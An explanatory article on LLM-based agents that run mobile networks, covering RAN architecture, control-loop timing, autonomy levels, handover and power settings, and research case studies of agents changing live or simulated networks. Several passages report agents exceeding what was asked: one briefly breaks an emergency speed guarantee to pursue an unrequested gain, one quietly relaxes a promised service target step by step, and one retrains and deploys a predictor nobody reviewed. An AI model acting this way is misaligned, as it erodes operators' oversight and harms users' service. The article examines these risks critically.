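# AI agents that run telecom networks: what they change without human approval, and the risks

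## How is a mobile network run, and where does an AI agent fit in?

AI agents in telecom operations are programs that monitor a mobile network and change how it runs to meet a goal the operator sets. Most recent ones rely on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. An agent reads measurements, drafts a plan, calls software tools that query or reconfigure equipment, and then reads the results. For much of this work, an engineer used to approve each proposed change before it took effect, a rule called per-step approval. Operators including Deutsche Telekom now run agents on live networks, and some operators have dropped that rule for certain kinds of change.

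### The path of a phone's data

When a phone requests a video, it transmits by radio to an antenna on a nearby mast. The area and frequency that one transmitter serves is a cell, and a mast usually carries several. The antenna connects to a base station. *Intelligence as a Founding Principle* (Chih-Lin I, Hao Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a modern base station design with three parts. A radio unit sends and receives the signal. A distributed unit schedules which phone may use the channel at each instant. A central unit manages each phone's connection, including the handover, which moves the connection to another cell when the phone moves out of range. Masts, antennas and base stations together make up the radio access network, or RAN.

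The request travels from the base station across the transport network, which consists of the links and routers between the masts and the operator's central sites. *LLM-Powered Agentic AI for 5G/6G Networks* (Ameur, Mekrache and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which a central controller with a view of the whole layout picks the routes. The request then reaches the core network, where one function registers the phone and tracks its location, another sets up its data session, and a third forwards the data to the internet. The video comes back the same way.

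How much damage a fault does depends on where in this chain it occurs. A failed cell affects a few streets, and neighbouring cells may cover part of the gap. A core failure can cut off customers across a country even when every mast is working. James Crawshaw of the research firm Omdia writes in *Embracing Agentic AI to reach Autonomous Network Level 4* (2025) that the core accounts for a smaller share of an operator's spending than other parts of the network but has an outsized effect on stability.

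### What the staff watch and change

Most of the people who run a mobile network work in or around a network operations centre (NOC), where screens show equipment alarms and key performance indicators (KPIs), such as the share of calls that drop. When something breaks, someone opens a trouble ticket, which tracks the fault until it is closed, and looks for the root cause. Even when nothing is broken, staff adjust transmit power and antenna tilt, change the thresholds for handovers between cells, put lightly loaded cells to sleep, reroute traffic and install new software.

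The *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) from the industry association TM Forum separates network operations center (NOC) work from site work. NOC operations cover every production task that needs no site visit, from analysis and prediction to decisions, dispatch and remote changes. Site operations cover the rest, such as fitting equipment or swapping a faulty circuit board. AI agents take on NOC work, but technicians still have to make the site visits.

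Crawshaw splits troubleshooting in the core among a monitoring engineer, a core network engineer and a manager who makes the decision. In this account, agents can automate the engineers' work, while the manager still decides but gets better information sooner. That is a fairly conservative role for agents, and the volume of work creates pressure to automate more. An operator may run millions of cells and service configurations from several suppliers, and Telecoms Tech News, in *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026), reports more alarms each day than a control room can meaningfully read.

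### Scripts, self-organizing functions and agents

Mobile networks have long used automation. The simplest form is a fixed script, which runs steps that engineers wrote in advance, in the same order every time. For example, a script might restart a process when a particular alarm appears. Crawshaw argues that scripts and rules are still the better choice for stable, clearly defined jobs such as repetitive provisioning, because their behavior is predictable.

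4G introduced self-organizing network functions, specified by the standards body 3GPP, which continuously measure and adjust the radio network. One function keeps each cell's list of neighbours up to date, another shifts load between cells, and others tune handovers or switch cells off to save energy. As Chih-Lin I and colleagues explain, in the common distributed form the operator sets a performance target and the equipment supplier's software, inside the base station, determines how to meet it. The software measures, decides, acts and measures again with no person involved, which is called a closed loop. Automated systems were therefore changing live networks without approval for each step before language models were used for this. But each function handles one narrow job, with a known set of adjustable values and an algorithm tested for that job.

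An agent built on a language model has no such fixed procedure. Ameur and colleagues write its behaviour at step $t$ as

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, m_t, G), \qquad m_{t+1} = U(m_t, o_t, a_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is what the agent observes (alarms, KPIs, the reply from a tool), $m_t$ is its memory and $G$ is the goal. The language model, $\pi_\theta$, assigns probabilities to possible actions $a_t$, and the agent takes one of them. The rule $U$ then updates the memory with what happened. The agent keeps recent measurements and unfinished reasoning in short-term memory, and past incidents, earlier configuration changes and the operator's policies in long-term memory. A tool can be anything with a software interface, such as a database of cell settings, a traffic forecast or the system that writes new values to a base station.

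In practice, the agent queries some counters, sees that one cell is congested, queries the neighbouring cells, forms a plan, and changes the plan if the next reading contradicts it. NVIDIA, in *How Telcos Build Autonomous Networks with Agentic AI*, calls the software around the model a harness. The harness tracks the session, determines when to fetch more context and selects the tools. NVIDIA sells components for building such systems, but its description matches the academic one.

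An agent lets the operator deal with cases for which nobody wrote a script. However, the same observation can lead to a different action on another day, which the formula shows with the symbol $\sim$, meaning "drawn from". The equipment maker Ericsson promotes agents in *Networks that reason and act*, but concedes there that generative AI is non-deterministic and prone to hallucination (confident output with no basis in fact), while telecom networks require consistency. For reasons of speed, Ericsson would also leave processes with strict real-time requirements to dedicated systems.

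### How fast each decision has to be

A mobile network runs many control loops at once, and they differ in speed by a factor of a million or more. The fastest are in the base station, where the distributed unit decides in every slot, a period of a millisecond or less, which phones send and receive. The slowest involve planners, who take hours or much longer to decide where capacity should go. Engineers or the supplier's closed software used to make the decisions that fall between these two speeds.

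The RAN intelligent controller, or RIC, opened up that middle range. Five operators (AT&T, China Mobile, Deutsche Telekom, NTT DOCOMO and Orange) launched the O-RAN Alliance in 2018 to get base stations whose parts could come from different suppliers, and to be able to choose the algorithms that steer them. A RIC is a platform that hosts such algorithms as applications, somewhat as a phone hosts apps. There are two kinds:

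- The non-real-time RIC hosts rApps. ETSI's *O-RAN Architecture Description* (2026) gives a typical cycle of one second or more.
- The near-real-time RIC hosts xApps, which work on cycles from about 10 milliseconds up to a second.

The base station handles any control decision that must be made in under 10 milliseconds. Researchers have proposed another type of app, the dApp, that would let outside software run there too, because a round trip to an external controller can take longer than the scheduler has to decide.

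Chih-Lin I and colleagues use traffic steering to show how the two kinds of application divide the work. An rApp looks at performance trends across many cells and writes a load-balancing policy. An xApp applies that policy to current radio measurements when it picks a handover target for one phone. To save energy, the rApp works out how far a large antenna array can shrink while still meeting the service requirements, and passes those limits to the xApp. The xApp then picks a configuration within those limits to suit current conditions, and the distributed unit applies it.

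ETSI says that, for any given use, the slow loop has to be *significantly* slower than the fast one, or the whole system may not be stable. Intuitively, the fast loop needs time to settle. If the slow loop revises its policy too early, it reacts to a disturbance that the fast loop was about to remove.

Where an application runs depends partly on speed. *AI-Native Open RAN* (2026) adds two requirements: the equipment, such as a base station, has to expose the measurements the application needs, and it has to accept the actions the application tries to take.

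### Why language models sit in the slower loops

Language models take time to respond because they produce an answer piece by piece. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this delay in *Intent Interpretation at RIC Timescales*. They gave several models a table of measurements from the cells and plain-language instructions, such as to give emergency video priority around a stadium until an event ends. Each model had to turn the instruction into a policy that network software could apply. The median time this took ranged from 0.286 to 2.35 seconds, depending on the model. Passing the policy to a base station took less than 25 milliseconds, so nearly all of the delay came from the model.

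The question for the near-real-time RIC is how often the whole thing finishes within its one-second budget, which they define as

$$\phi = \Pr(\ell + \delta \le 1\ \text{s})$$

where $\ell$ is the model's decision time and $\delta$ is the time until the base station confirms the change. Two of the three commercially hosted language models they tried, GLM-5.3-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash, met the budget on 17.9% and 0% of calls. A "decision model" called Jev-1.13.0, which picks values from a declared menu instead of writing text, met it on 99.8%. And this was a single act of interpretation. An agent that reads, plans and calls tools may need several calls to its model. Li and colleagues cite an earlier system, MX-AI, in which agents connected to a real base station took 1 to 12 seconds per round trip.

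In a simulation of 21 cells under standard conditions, Li and colleagues found that none of the hosted language models led to measurably more breaches of the service targets than the fast decision model did, so they could not show that slower models give phone users worse service. They also compared two ways of using a language model. In one, the model interpreted the instruction once and left an ordinary numerical xApp to follow the radio conditions. In the other, the model itself set priorities for each cell every second. The second method brought no clear reduction in breaches, and it clearly increased them in five of 28 comparisons. This is one task in one simulator, but it suggests that a language model is a poor choice for the fast loop of moment-to-moment radio control, even where it can keep up.

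The system in *EvoRIC* (2026) is an exception. It runs a small, specially trained language model inside the near-real-time RIC, fast enough for a sub-second window, and sends on only actions that pass a validity check. In *Leveraging AI Agents for Autonomous Networks*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead keep the language model in the slow loop. Their agent controls how densely the base station packs data into the radio signal, which has to follow the channel within milliseconds. The language model translates a person's instruction into new priorities, a small neural network makes each choice in under 10 milliseconds, and fixed rules check the command before it goes out. They report 4% more downlink throughput than the usual method. Ameur and colleagues reach the same general design in their survey of the field, concluding that language models can't meet the sub-10-millisecond deadlines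 and so have to sit at the top of a hierarchy, with faster software underneath.

For most purposes, an AI agent in a mobile network is an rApp or management software above the RIC. Ericsson's products take the first approach by adding agent abilities to rApps that already optimise the network. Another agent coordinates these rApps.

### The autonomy levels

Operators describe how much they have automated using a scale from TM Forum, modelled on the levels for self-driving cars. The scale divides a job into five activities: setting the goal (the "intent"), noticing what is happening, analysing why, deciding what to do, and carrying it out. Each level assigns each activity to people, the system or both.

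| Level | Name | What the system does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manual | Assists with monitoring | All five activities |
| 1 | Assisted | Shares in noticing and carrying out | Analyse, decide, set goals; share the rest |
| 2 | Partial autonomy | Carries out changes; shares in noticing and analysing | Decide, set goals; share in noticing and analysing |
| 3 | Conditional autonomy | Notices and carries out; shares in analysing and deciding | Set goals; share in analysing and deciding |
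| 4 | High autonomy | Notices, analyses, decides and carries out | Share in setting goals |
| 5 | Full autonomy | All five, in every scenario | None of the five |

The decision row matters most. Up to Level 2, people make the decisions. At Level 3, people and the system share them, and at Level 4 the system makes them. TM Forum calls this step a "significant leap" from machines that assist human decision-makers to machines that decide. Per-step approval largely ends here, because people who no longer take part in the decision no longer approve each change.

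Human approval can end before Level 4 or continue into it. 3GPP has its own, more detailed version of the levels. Its text on fault management, which iTecSpec reproduces in *Generic autonomous network level*, allows a Level 3 system to choose the recovery action for certain faults, within instructions that people have specified. At Level 4, the system also writes those instructions in some scenarios. TM Forum's target for Level 4 fault management is automatic repair of whatever staff can fix remotely, with manual review for certain cases.

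TM Forum applies a Level 4 label to a "scenario", meaning one kind of work in one part of the network, such as fault management in the RAN, rather than to a whole network. Telecoms Tech News reports that Australia's NBN Co earned a Level 4 validation in June 2026 for service assurance on its fixed wireless network. Its agent manages atmospheric ducting, a weather condition that bends radio signals. The agent predicts the degradation, finds the cause, applies a fix and can roll it back (restore the earlier settings), all without human intervention "in the standard operational flow". By June 2026, TM Forum had awarded 40 Level 4 validations to 17 operators.

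Ratings for entire operators are much less reliable. In *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*, Fierce Network summarises a March 2026 TM Forum report that places most operators between Levels 2 and 3, with 21% of survey respondents putting their company at Level 3 or above. The consultancy Accenture found 79% of telecom companies still at Level 0 or 1. These findings can't both be right if the levels mean the same thing in each, and TM Forum itself judged its rating tool too subjective. The scenario validations are more informative because readers can at least check which job each one covers.

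### Four degrees of authority

The levels rate how automated a job is, not what a particular piece of software has permission to do. Permission matters more for the question of approval, and it helps to distinguish four degrees of it.

1. **Read.** The agent collects and interprets data. It can mislead an engineer, but it can't alter the network.
2. **Recommend.** The agent proposes a change, and an engineer who agrees makes it with the usual tools.
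3. **Act after approval.** The agent prepares the change and holds it until a person accepts, then applies it.
4. **Act alone.** The agent applies the change. People may see it afterwards in a log.

An agent that acts after approval is technically very different from one that only recommends, because it already has the access it needs to reconfigure equipment. Letting it act alone may take no more than a change of policy. To an engineer the two look alike, since in both cases nothing happens without approval. Crawshaw's description of Level 2, where operators use AI mainly to monitor and recommend, covers the first two degrees. Wu and colleagues argue that assistants that only give advice can't take a network past Level 3.

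An agent can have more autonomy for some actions than for others. In Ericsson's troubleshooting system, the agents list possible repairs, carry out some themselves and pass others to staff, according to the operator's policy. NVIDIA recommends explicit approval thresholds in higher-risk domains, so that staff review a proposal before anything changes in production. It is therefore more useful to ask which changes an operator's agent may make alone, and on how many cells, than whether the agent is "autonomous".

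Nobody can approve a decision that has to be made in 50 milliseconds, so self-organizing functions and xApps have always acted without approval, within limits that people set beforehand. Language-model agents work in slower control loops, where a person has time to review decisions. Operators can choose to remove approval there, but then the agent or its guardrails (checks outside the agent) must catch whatever the approver used to catch. So far, operators have mostly removed approval only for routine cases. Telecoms Tech News cites the research firm TeckNexus, which tracks 50 operators and found none that had removed the human reviewer from exception handling.

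## How does an agent rebalance traffic, capacity and radio settings?

An agent rebalances a radio network by changing a few settings: when phones move between cells, how strongly and in which direction a cell transmits, which cells and carriers are on, and how much of a cell's capacity each service gets. (A carrier is one block of radio frequencies, and a site often transmits several.) Almost every adjustment helps some users but harms others, or saves energy but gives users worse service.

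### Moving phones with handover offsets

The gentlest way to relieve a busy cell is to hand some of its phones to a neighbour. The base station gives each phone a rule for comparing cells, and the phone reports back when a neighbour satisfies it. Between cells on the same frequency, the usual rule is event A3. 3GPP's *8.1.4 Handover* gives its entry condition as

$$M_n + O_{fn} + O_{cn} - Hys > M_p + O_{fp} + O_{cp} + Off$$

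The left side is the neighbouring cell's score, and the right side is the score of the serving cell, which the phone is using now.

- $M_n$ and $M_p$ are the phone's measurements of the neighbour and the serving cell, before any offsets. Signal strength is in dBm, a logarithmic scale on which −95 is stronger than −96 and a 3 dB difference is a factor of two in power.
- $O_{fn}$ and $O_{fp}$ are offsets for the frequency that each cell uses.
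- $O_{cn}$ and $O_{cp}$ are the cell individual offsets. A positive $O_{cn}$ makes the neighbour look stronger than it is.
- $Hys$ is the hysteresis, a margin that stops a phone from flipping back and forth between two similar cells.
- $Off$ is the A3 offset, the general lead a neighbour needs over the serving cell.

The condition must hold for a set period, called the time to trigger, before the phone sends its report, as 3GPP's *5.5 Measurements* specifies. The base station then decides whether to move the phone to another cell. *Enabling AI-Native Mobility in 6G* (2026), which presents measurements from a real network, describes phones that met the condition but stayed on the same cell. It lists load balancing and admission control (a check on whether to accept another phone) among the possible reasons.

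Suppose a phone receives its serving cell at −95 dBm and a neighbour at −96 dBm. The hysteresis is 1 dB, the A3 offset is 2 dB and the other terms are zero. Then

$$-96 + O_{cn} - 1 > -95 + 2 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad O_{cn} > 4\ \text{dB}$$

With no individual offset, the phone stays on its current cell. If the agent sets the neighbour's offset to 5 dB, the left side rises to −92, which is above the right side's −93, so the phone reports the neighbour and can move to it.

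Suppose the serving cell is at 85% load and the neighbour is at 40%. The 4G scheme in *Modeling, implementation and performance analysis of mobility load balancing* (2016) starts a transfer when the first cell's load passes a threshold and the second has enough room, so this pair would probably qualify. Before the change, phones moved to the neighbour once its signal was more than 3 dB stronger. With the 5 dB offset, they move while it is still up to 2 dB weaker, so all the phones in that 5 dB band change cells. Some of them get a stronger signal, but others get a weaker one. The phone in the example loses 1 dB, and the worst-placed phones lose almost 2 dB.

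If both cells use the same frequency, the phone loses more than the drop in signal strength suggests, because the cell it just left becomes its main source of interference and is the busier of the two. In a rough calculation that ignores noise and other interference, each cell interferes in proportion to its load, and the move takes the busy cell from 85% to 70%. The example phone's signal is then about 5 dB above the interference before the move and about 0.5 dB above it afterwards. By Shannon's capacity formula, $\log_2(1 + S/I)$, each unit of spectrum carries a little over half as much data to that phone after the move. If every phone that moved were like this one, the traffic that used 15 percentage points of the old cell's capacity would need about 28 points of the new one's, taking it from 40% to 68%.

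The transfer may still be worth making because it leaves neither cell close to full. But it increases the total radio capacity in use, and an agent that measures only the busy cell's load won't detect that increase.

The same rule decides when a phone returns to its old cell, with the two cells' roles swapped. If the agent leaves the offset in that direction at zero, the phone returns when the old cell is more than 3 dB stronger. Phones then leave when the neighbour is 2 dB weaker and return when it is 3 dB weaker. This shrinks the gap between the two thresholds from 6 dB to 1 dB, which ordinary signal fluctuations will often cross. With an offset of 7 dB, the two conditions would overlap, and a phone for which the neighbour was 3.5 dB weaker would keep switching between the cells. The agent can restore the gap by setting the reverse offset to −5 dB, but then a phone moving back towards the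 old cell stays on the neighbour until it is 8 dB weaker, and the call may drop first. *Machine Learning Aided Holistic Handover Optimization* (2022) therefore treats edge users' signal strength, handover success and load balance as goals to optimise together.

The individual offset is a convenient setting for an agent because it affects only one pair of cells. The A3 offset and hysteresis are common to all the cells on a frequency, according to *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobility Robustness Optimization* (2025). That paper and the trigger rule in *Dual-Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Handover Optimization* (2026) both put the individual offset on the opposite side of the inequality from 3GPP, so a positive value makes handover harder. A language model that mixed up the two conventions would keep phones in the cell it was supposed to empty. It could also get the units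 wrong, since an A3 offset of 3 dB appears in the message as the number 6 in one of 3GPP's test configurations. A simple range check would catch neither mistake, because the wrong values are still within the allowed range.

### Transmit power and antenna tilt

More transmit power gives every phone in the cell a stronger signal and extends the cell's reach, but it also causes more interference in the cells around it. *The LLM as a Network Operator* (Giwa, Adewole and colleagues, 2025) uses this as an example of a physical consequence that a model trained on text still has to learn.

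Lowering a cell's power saves some electricity, reduces interference and moves phones to other cells. In the A3 condition, a 5 dB cut in the serving cell's power lowers $M_p$ by 5 dB, which shifts the border exactly as far as a 5 dB individual offset would. Unlike the offset, the power cut also weakens the signal by 5 dB for every phone that stays on the cell, including those deep inside buildings that had little signal to spare.

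Tilting an antenna further down concentrates the signal near the mast and keeps it out of the next cell, but weakens coverage at the edge. Tilting it up does the opposite. On many sites, software can change the tilt remotely. *From Intents to Actions* (Demirel, Soldati and Wang, 2026) names tilt as something an agent might adjust to improve coverage, but doesn't test this. It puts this kind of cell shaping on a timescale of minutes to hours.

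### Switching carriers and cells off

A base station draws power even when hardly anyone is using it, so operators can save energy at night by putting parts of the network to sleep. Giwa and colleagues describe how an agent might do this. The operator asks for lower energy use in a downtown district between midnight and 6 a.m., and the agent writes a policy under which xApps may put carriers to sleep. The agent then checks the energy saved and the speeds users are getting, and revises the policy.

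The agent first has to find a cell or carrier with little traffic and check that another one covers the same area and has spare capacity. It then moves the remaining phones by handover, for example with the offsets described above, before switching the cell off. If it switched the cell off first, those phones would lose their connections and have to search for a new cell. Afterwards, the agent has to keep monitoring the load on neighbouring cells so that it can switch the cell back on in time.

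Switching off a carrier is usually safer than switching off a whole cell. Many sites use a low-frequency carrier for reach and add higher-frequency ones for capacity, so turning off a higher one reduces speed but leaves people connected. If a whole cell is switched off, its neighbours have to reach further, and some spots may have no signal at all, even for emergency calls. The agent can struggle to detect these gaps because phones with no signal send no measurements. A coverage hole can therefore look like an absence of traffic in the data, which seems a good reason to keep the cell off.

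Switching off cells or carriers has the least evidence. Giwa and colleagues present a concept without experiments, and Demirel and colleagues mention switching off carriers only as an illustration. In the energy-saving study discussed below, the agent lowers transmit power but leaves every cell on.

### Shares for network slices

A scheduler divides a cell's capacity into small units of time and frequency called resource blocks. When several network slices share the cell, the operator can reserve blocks for one slice, give it priority or cap the speed of another. This protects a service that needs a guarantee, such as video from emergency crews. In a full cell, any capacity one slice gains comes from the others, and reserved blocks can sit idle if their slice doesn't use them, even while other users wait.

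A cap is the easiest of these changes to test because it takes effect immediately and needs no handovers. It is also easy to forget, and a cap that made sense during an emergency will keep slowing users' connections until it is removed.

### From a goal to numbers

An operator's goal usually describes a result, like "keep streaming above 7 Mbps", without mentioning any of the settings above, so someone has to work out what the goal means in numbers. Demirel and colleagues and three other groups have built systems in which a language model does this. *Intent-Based Network for RAN Management with Large Language Models* (Bimo, Canaveras Galdon and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to save energy. *AgentRAN* (Elkael, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) uses several to share capacity between two slices. Wu and colleagues built the agent that adjusts how densely a base station packs data. None of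 the four systems ran on a live public network.

| Study | Where it ran | What the language model sets | What carries it out | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demirel and colleagues | Simulator, several 5G cells | Objective and service targets | Trained controller, in under a millisecond | Standard method and separately trained controllers |
| Bimo and colleagues | Simulator, 2 base stations, 18 stationary phones | Transmit power | The base station, with no added controller | The system's own starting state |
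| Elkael and colleagues | Indoor lab, over the air, 3 modems | Signal targets and speed caps | Power control and scheduling software | None |
| Wu and colleagues | Lab, over the air, 2 phones | Weights for errors, speed and delay | Small neural network, in under 10 milliseconds | Standard method |

Demirel and colleagues, who work at Ericsson, have the most explicit translation step. Their language model turns the goal into an optimisation problem:

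$$\max_x\ k_{\text{obj}}(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad k_i(x) \ge b_i \ \ \text{or} \ \ k_i(x) \le b_i$$

Here $x$ is what the controller can adjust, $k_{\text{obj}}$ is the KPI to improve, and each $b_i$ is a limit on some other KPI $k_i$. The template also records the unit, the service, how to average the measurements, and whether a limit applies to each user or to the whole cell. For example, "minimum user rate above 7 Mbps" is recorded as throughput, minimum, per user, at least 7.

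A small model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, was tested on 1,000 instructions it had not been trained on. It got the whole template right 11.3% of the time without special training, and 98% of the time after training on 90,000 examples. Both versions always produced correctly formatted output, so a format check would have caught none of their mistakes. Half of the 20 errors left after training involved the scope, such as applying a limit to the wrong group of users. The instructions were synthetic, so the model may well score lower on requests that people type during a shift.

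Wu and colleagues ask much less of their model, which returns three weights that add up to 1, for errors, throughput and delay. In the prompt's worked examples, a request for extreme reliability gets 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and a request that puts throughput first gets 0.3, 0.7 and 0. Software can easily check that the answer is well formed, but not whether 0.8 was a better choice than 0.7.

In Bimo and colleagues' system, the operator has already put the goal into a structured message, for example that cell 7 should deliver more than 800,000 bits per joule of energy. The language model must then find a transmit power that achieves it. Elkael and colleagues' system instead uses ordinary language throughout. A manager agent splits the operator's instruction into one for a power agent and one for a scheduling agent. In all ten trials, the two instructions contained the information needed to meet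 the goal.

### What the fast controller does

In two of the studies, agents control link adaptation, the choice of how densely to pack data into each transmission. Denser packing carries more data, but more blocks arrive damaged and the base station has to send them again. The standard method, outer-loop link adaptation (OLLA), adjusts the density based on which blocks succeed or fail, to hold a target error rate.

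Demirel and colleagues trained a controller to deliver many bits per packet while using few radio resources, with a weight $\omega$ between 0 and 1 setting the balance between the two aims. As $\omega$ rises, the controller becomes more aggressive, and the share of blocks that fail goes from almost none near 0 to about 60% near 1. Throughput peaks at about 0.34, and the data carried per unit of spectrum peaks at about 0.5. The slow part of the system is much simpler as a result, because it only has to find a good value of $\omega$ for each service. Another agent does this once a second by Bayesian optimisation. It tries a value, fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses the model to pick the next value. The language model is used again only when this agent reports that a target is consistently out of reach.

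One test combined ordinary broadband with a service that needed 99.99% reliability. The system settled on an $\omega$ of about 0 for the reliable service and 0.45 for broadband. Reliability exceeded 99.99% for 94% of a two-minute simulation. The reliable service had fewer block errors than under OLLA, but OLLA was fairly easy to beat on this measure because the researchers had set it to aim for 1% block errors on that service. Broadband throughput was comparable to that of a controller trained only for throughput. The more useful result is that one controller could serve both goals without retraining.

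Wu and colleagues tested their agent over the air, with five runs of five minutes for each scenario. Average throughput rose 4%, from 308.4 Mbps with OLLA to 320.7 Mbps with the agent. In the reliability scenario, block errors fell from 0.059% to 0.009%. When they removed the small network that predicts errors a few transmissions ahead, throughput fell to 305.0 Mbps and block errors rose to 0.081%, both worse than OLLA. When they instead removed the memory of similar past situations, throughput was 311.5 Mbps and block errors were 0.012%.

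Most of the gain seems to come from prediction. The researchers never tested the system without the language model or with hand-chosen weights in its place, so the results don't show that the model contributed anything beyond convenience. The lab test also used only two phones, with a strong, steady signal. As Wu and colleagues point out, this leaves little room to improve on OLLA, but the test omitted the moving users and changing interference that make the job hard.

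### An emergency on the testbed

In an experiment by Elkael and colleagues, agents using Claude Sonnet 4 repeatedly adjusted a live radio link. Two modems stood in for home broadband and a third for battery-powered security cameras. The agents received recent measurements, their past decisions and the limits on what they could change. A power agent set a target for signal quality about once a second, and conventional software adjusted the modems' power in every transmission slot to reach it. A scheduling agent set speed caps for each slice.

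At first, each modem got about 20 Mbps. After 300 seconds, the operator announced an emergency and asked for at least 30 Mbps for the cameras. The scheduling agent capped the broadband slice, and the camera slice rose to between 30 and 40 Mbps. At around 350 seconds, the agent began raising the cap to test whether it could give broadband some speed back. This worked for a while, but then the camera slice dropped below its minimum. The agent detected the drop in the next measurements and cut the cap sharply, which restored the video.

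Elkael and colleagues rightly present this as successful closed-loop control, but the agent also briefly broke an emergency guarantee because it was trying to improve something nobody had asked it to improve at that moment. The feedback could correct the mistake only after the cameras' connections had slowed, which was harmless on a testbed.

At 600 seconds the operator declared the incident over and asked the agents to save the cameras' batteries. The agents lowered the cameras' signal target, which cut power use by about 200 milliwatts compared with the emergency phase. A guardrail allowed at most 3 dB of change per cycle, so they lowered the target by 3 dB in several consecutive cycles to reach the level they wanted. Other limits kept the target between −15 and 18 dB and the speed caps between 3 and 100 Mbps.

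A step limit like this slows a bad change and gives it time to show up in the measurements, but it doesn't guarantee that the loop will settle. Giwa and colleagues show that the loop would settle on a single state if every pass brought any two starting states closer together, but they call proving this for a real radio network a major open problem. Elkael and colleagues also leave stability guarantees to future work. They repeated their experiment ten times with consistent results, but didn't compare their system with another algorithm, arguing that earlier systems can't take instructions in ordinary language. A short script with three sets of caps and signal targets would still have been a useful baseline.

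### Saving energy by lowering power

In the energy study by Bimo and colleagues, an agent built on Llama 3.1 70B controls the transmit power of a simulated base station, with no fast controller. The agent reads the current settings and past attempts, sets a new power, waits for the next performance report and tries again. In one run, it reduced the power from about 30 dBm to 11 dBm over four rounds, and energy efficiency rose from about 770,000 to 800,000 bits per joule.

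The 19 dB drop cut the cell's transmit power to roughly one-eightieth of its original level, a very large change for an efficiency gain of about 4%. Most of the gain came by the second round, but the power kept falling until the fourth. In the handover example, the same cut would lower the serving cell's signal from −95 to −114 dBm. The phone would then move to the neighbouring cell even without an offset, and that cell would carry the traffic and use the energy instead.

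Bimo and colleagues don't report how the changes affected users' speeds or coverage, and their 18 phones never moved. Bits per joule is a poor measure of harm to individuals, because a cell can score well while a few people at its edge lose service. The researchers compare the system only with its own starting point, so the study can't show that a language model did better than a simple rule that lowers the power step by step until efficiency stops rising. The study does show that the agent can run the whole loop, from goal to setting to measurement, without a person choosing the values.

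### When the target is out of reach

Bimo and colleagues also gave their system progressively harder targets. It reached 800,000 bits per joule on each of five attempts, taking two or three rounds depending on how much the language model adjusted the power. A target of 803,000 took four rounds. At 805,000, the agent reached the limit of its permitted adjustments after seven rounds, concluded that it had hit a plateau and stopped. Stopping is sensible here, but an operator would want to know what power level the agent leaves in place.

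Demirel and colleagues' system can instead change the target. In their test, the operator wanted the highest possible throughput for the cell and at least 7 Mbps for streaming users "whenever possible". For users with a very poor signal, 7 Mbps may be impossible, and trying to provide it takes capacity from everyone else. The system therefore monitors how often it misses the target. An alert starts when the share of misses rises above one threshold and ends only when it falls below a second, lower one. This hysteresis again stops the system from switching in and out of alert when the share hovers around a threshold.

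During an alert, a language model looks at the measurements and answers with "increase", "decrease" or "no change", plus a reason. It never chooses the amount. For a decrease, fixed code calculates

$$\Delta b = g_\downarrow \max\bigl(0,\ (b - \bar{x}) - d\bigr)$$

where $b$ is the current target, $\bar{x}$ is the average the users are actually getting, $d$ is a gap too small to act on, and $g_\downarrow$ sets how strongly to respond. The code then limits the size of the step and keeps the new target between a fixed minimum and maximum. It also limits how many changes one alert can cause and enforces a wait between them. In the example they give, users missed the target 60% of the time and averaged 6.92 Mbps, and the system lowered the target from 7.00 to 6.92.

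These limits apply to the target promised to users, which determines the radio settings. In the simulation, the cell's throughput rose by 4.79% once the system began relaxing that target. Part of the measured improvement therefore came from a decision to stop using capacity on the users with the worst signal. The operator had allowed this with the words "whenever possible", and the system logs every change with its reason. But small, well-explained reductions can still add up to a service level that the operator would have refused if the agent had proposed it all at once, so the fixed minimum matters more than the size of each step.

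### Replacing the controller itself

In their second experiment, Elkael and colleagues trained a small model to predict when a base station was about to interfere with another operator's network, using equipment that imitates radio conditions. Every 100 milliseconds, the model predicted whether a complaint would arrive within the next second. When it predicted one, an application stopped the phone concerned from using the shared frequencies. The model was 97% accurate on the route it had trained on, but accuracy fell to 43% when the phone moved into a new area.

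A language model monitoring the results detected the extra complaints and started retraining. Without an operator, the system collected fresh data, built a new version of the predictor, checked that it was more accurate and put it into service. Accuracy returned to 95% across both areas, averaged over ten repetitions. This is probably the most useful thing a slow agent does in any of the four studies, since a fast controller cannot detect when conditions no longer match its training data. It also gives the agent more authority than any offset or speed cap does, because a person who had approved the original predictor would now be running one that nobody had reviewed.

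## How does an agent handle a fault, and how often does it get it right?

An agent that handles a fault starts with symptoms, and most of its work is finding their cause. Only the last few steps change anything in the network. In tests from 2026, agents usually found a single real fault in a small network. They did much worse when several things had failed at once, when a ticket reported a fault that didn't exist, or when they had to gather evidence to support an answer.

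### One fault, from alarm to closed ticket

*CTBench* (Yan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault in which a computer at one site can't reach an address elsewhere in the network. The cause is that someone shut down two ports in the configuration of a switch called BoardLeaf-01. The test starts with the complaint and ends with the named cause, but handling a fault in live operation also involves work before and after those steps. For example, the operators' association GSMA offers its members a test platform with a fault agent that starts from alarms and goes on to suggest a repair.

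One fault usually sets off many alarms. Here, the devices at the far ends of the two dead links would report a lost connection, and monitoring systems would report that they can't reach the services behind those links. The agent groups alarms that started at about the same time on connected equipment. If it splits one fault's alarms into several groups, several people or agents investigate the same fault. Merging two separate faults into one group is worse, because the smaller fault gets no ticket of its own and nobody looks for it.

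The agent then opens a ticket with the symptoms, the affected users and a priority. Customers and field staff open tickets too, and they may blame the wrong device or describe a problem that isn't there. Setting the priority too low delays the repair, but a wrong description can do more harm because every later step starts from it.

The address could be unreachable for several reasons, such as a port that is off, a missing route or a firewall rule. The agent lists the possible causes and looks for evidence that would tell them apart. If it leaves the true cause off the list, it will probably find that cause late or not at all.

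Next, the agent runs read-only commands on the devices. For this fault, the experts who wrote the task listed three checks: the descriptions of the switch's ports, its current configuration, and the neighbouring devices it detects. Misreading a reply can do far more harm than mistyping a command, which the device rejects. For example, a command may return nothing because the agent lacks permission to run it. If the agent takes the empty reply as a sign of failure, it has false evidence for a wrong cause.

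A complete answer names both ports. A wrong answer mainly wastes time, as long as an engineer decides what to do with it. If the agent makes the repair on its own, it may change a healthy device while the real fault continues.

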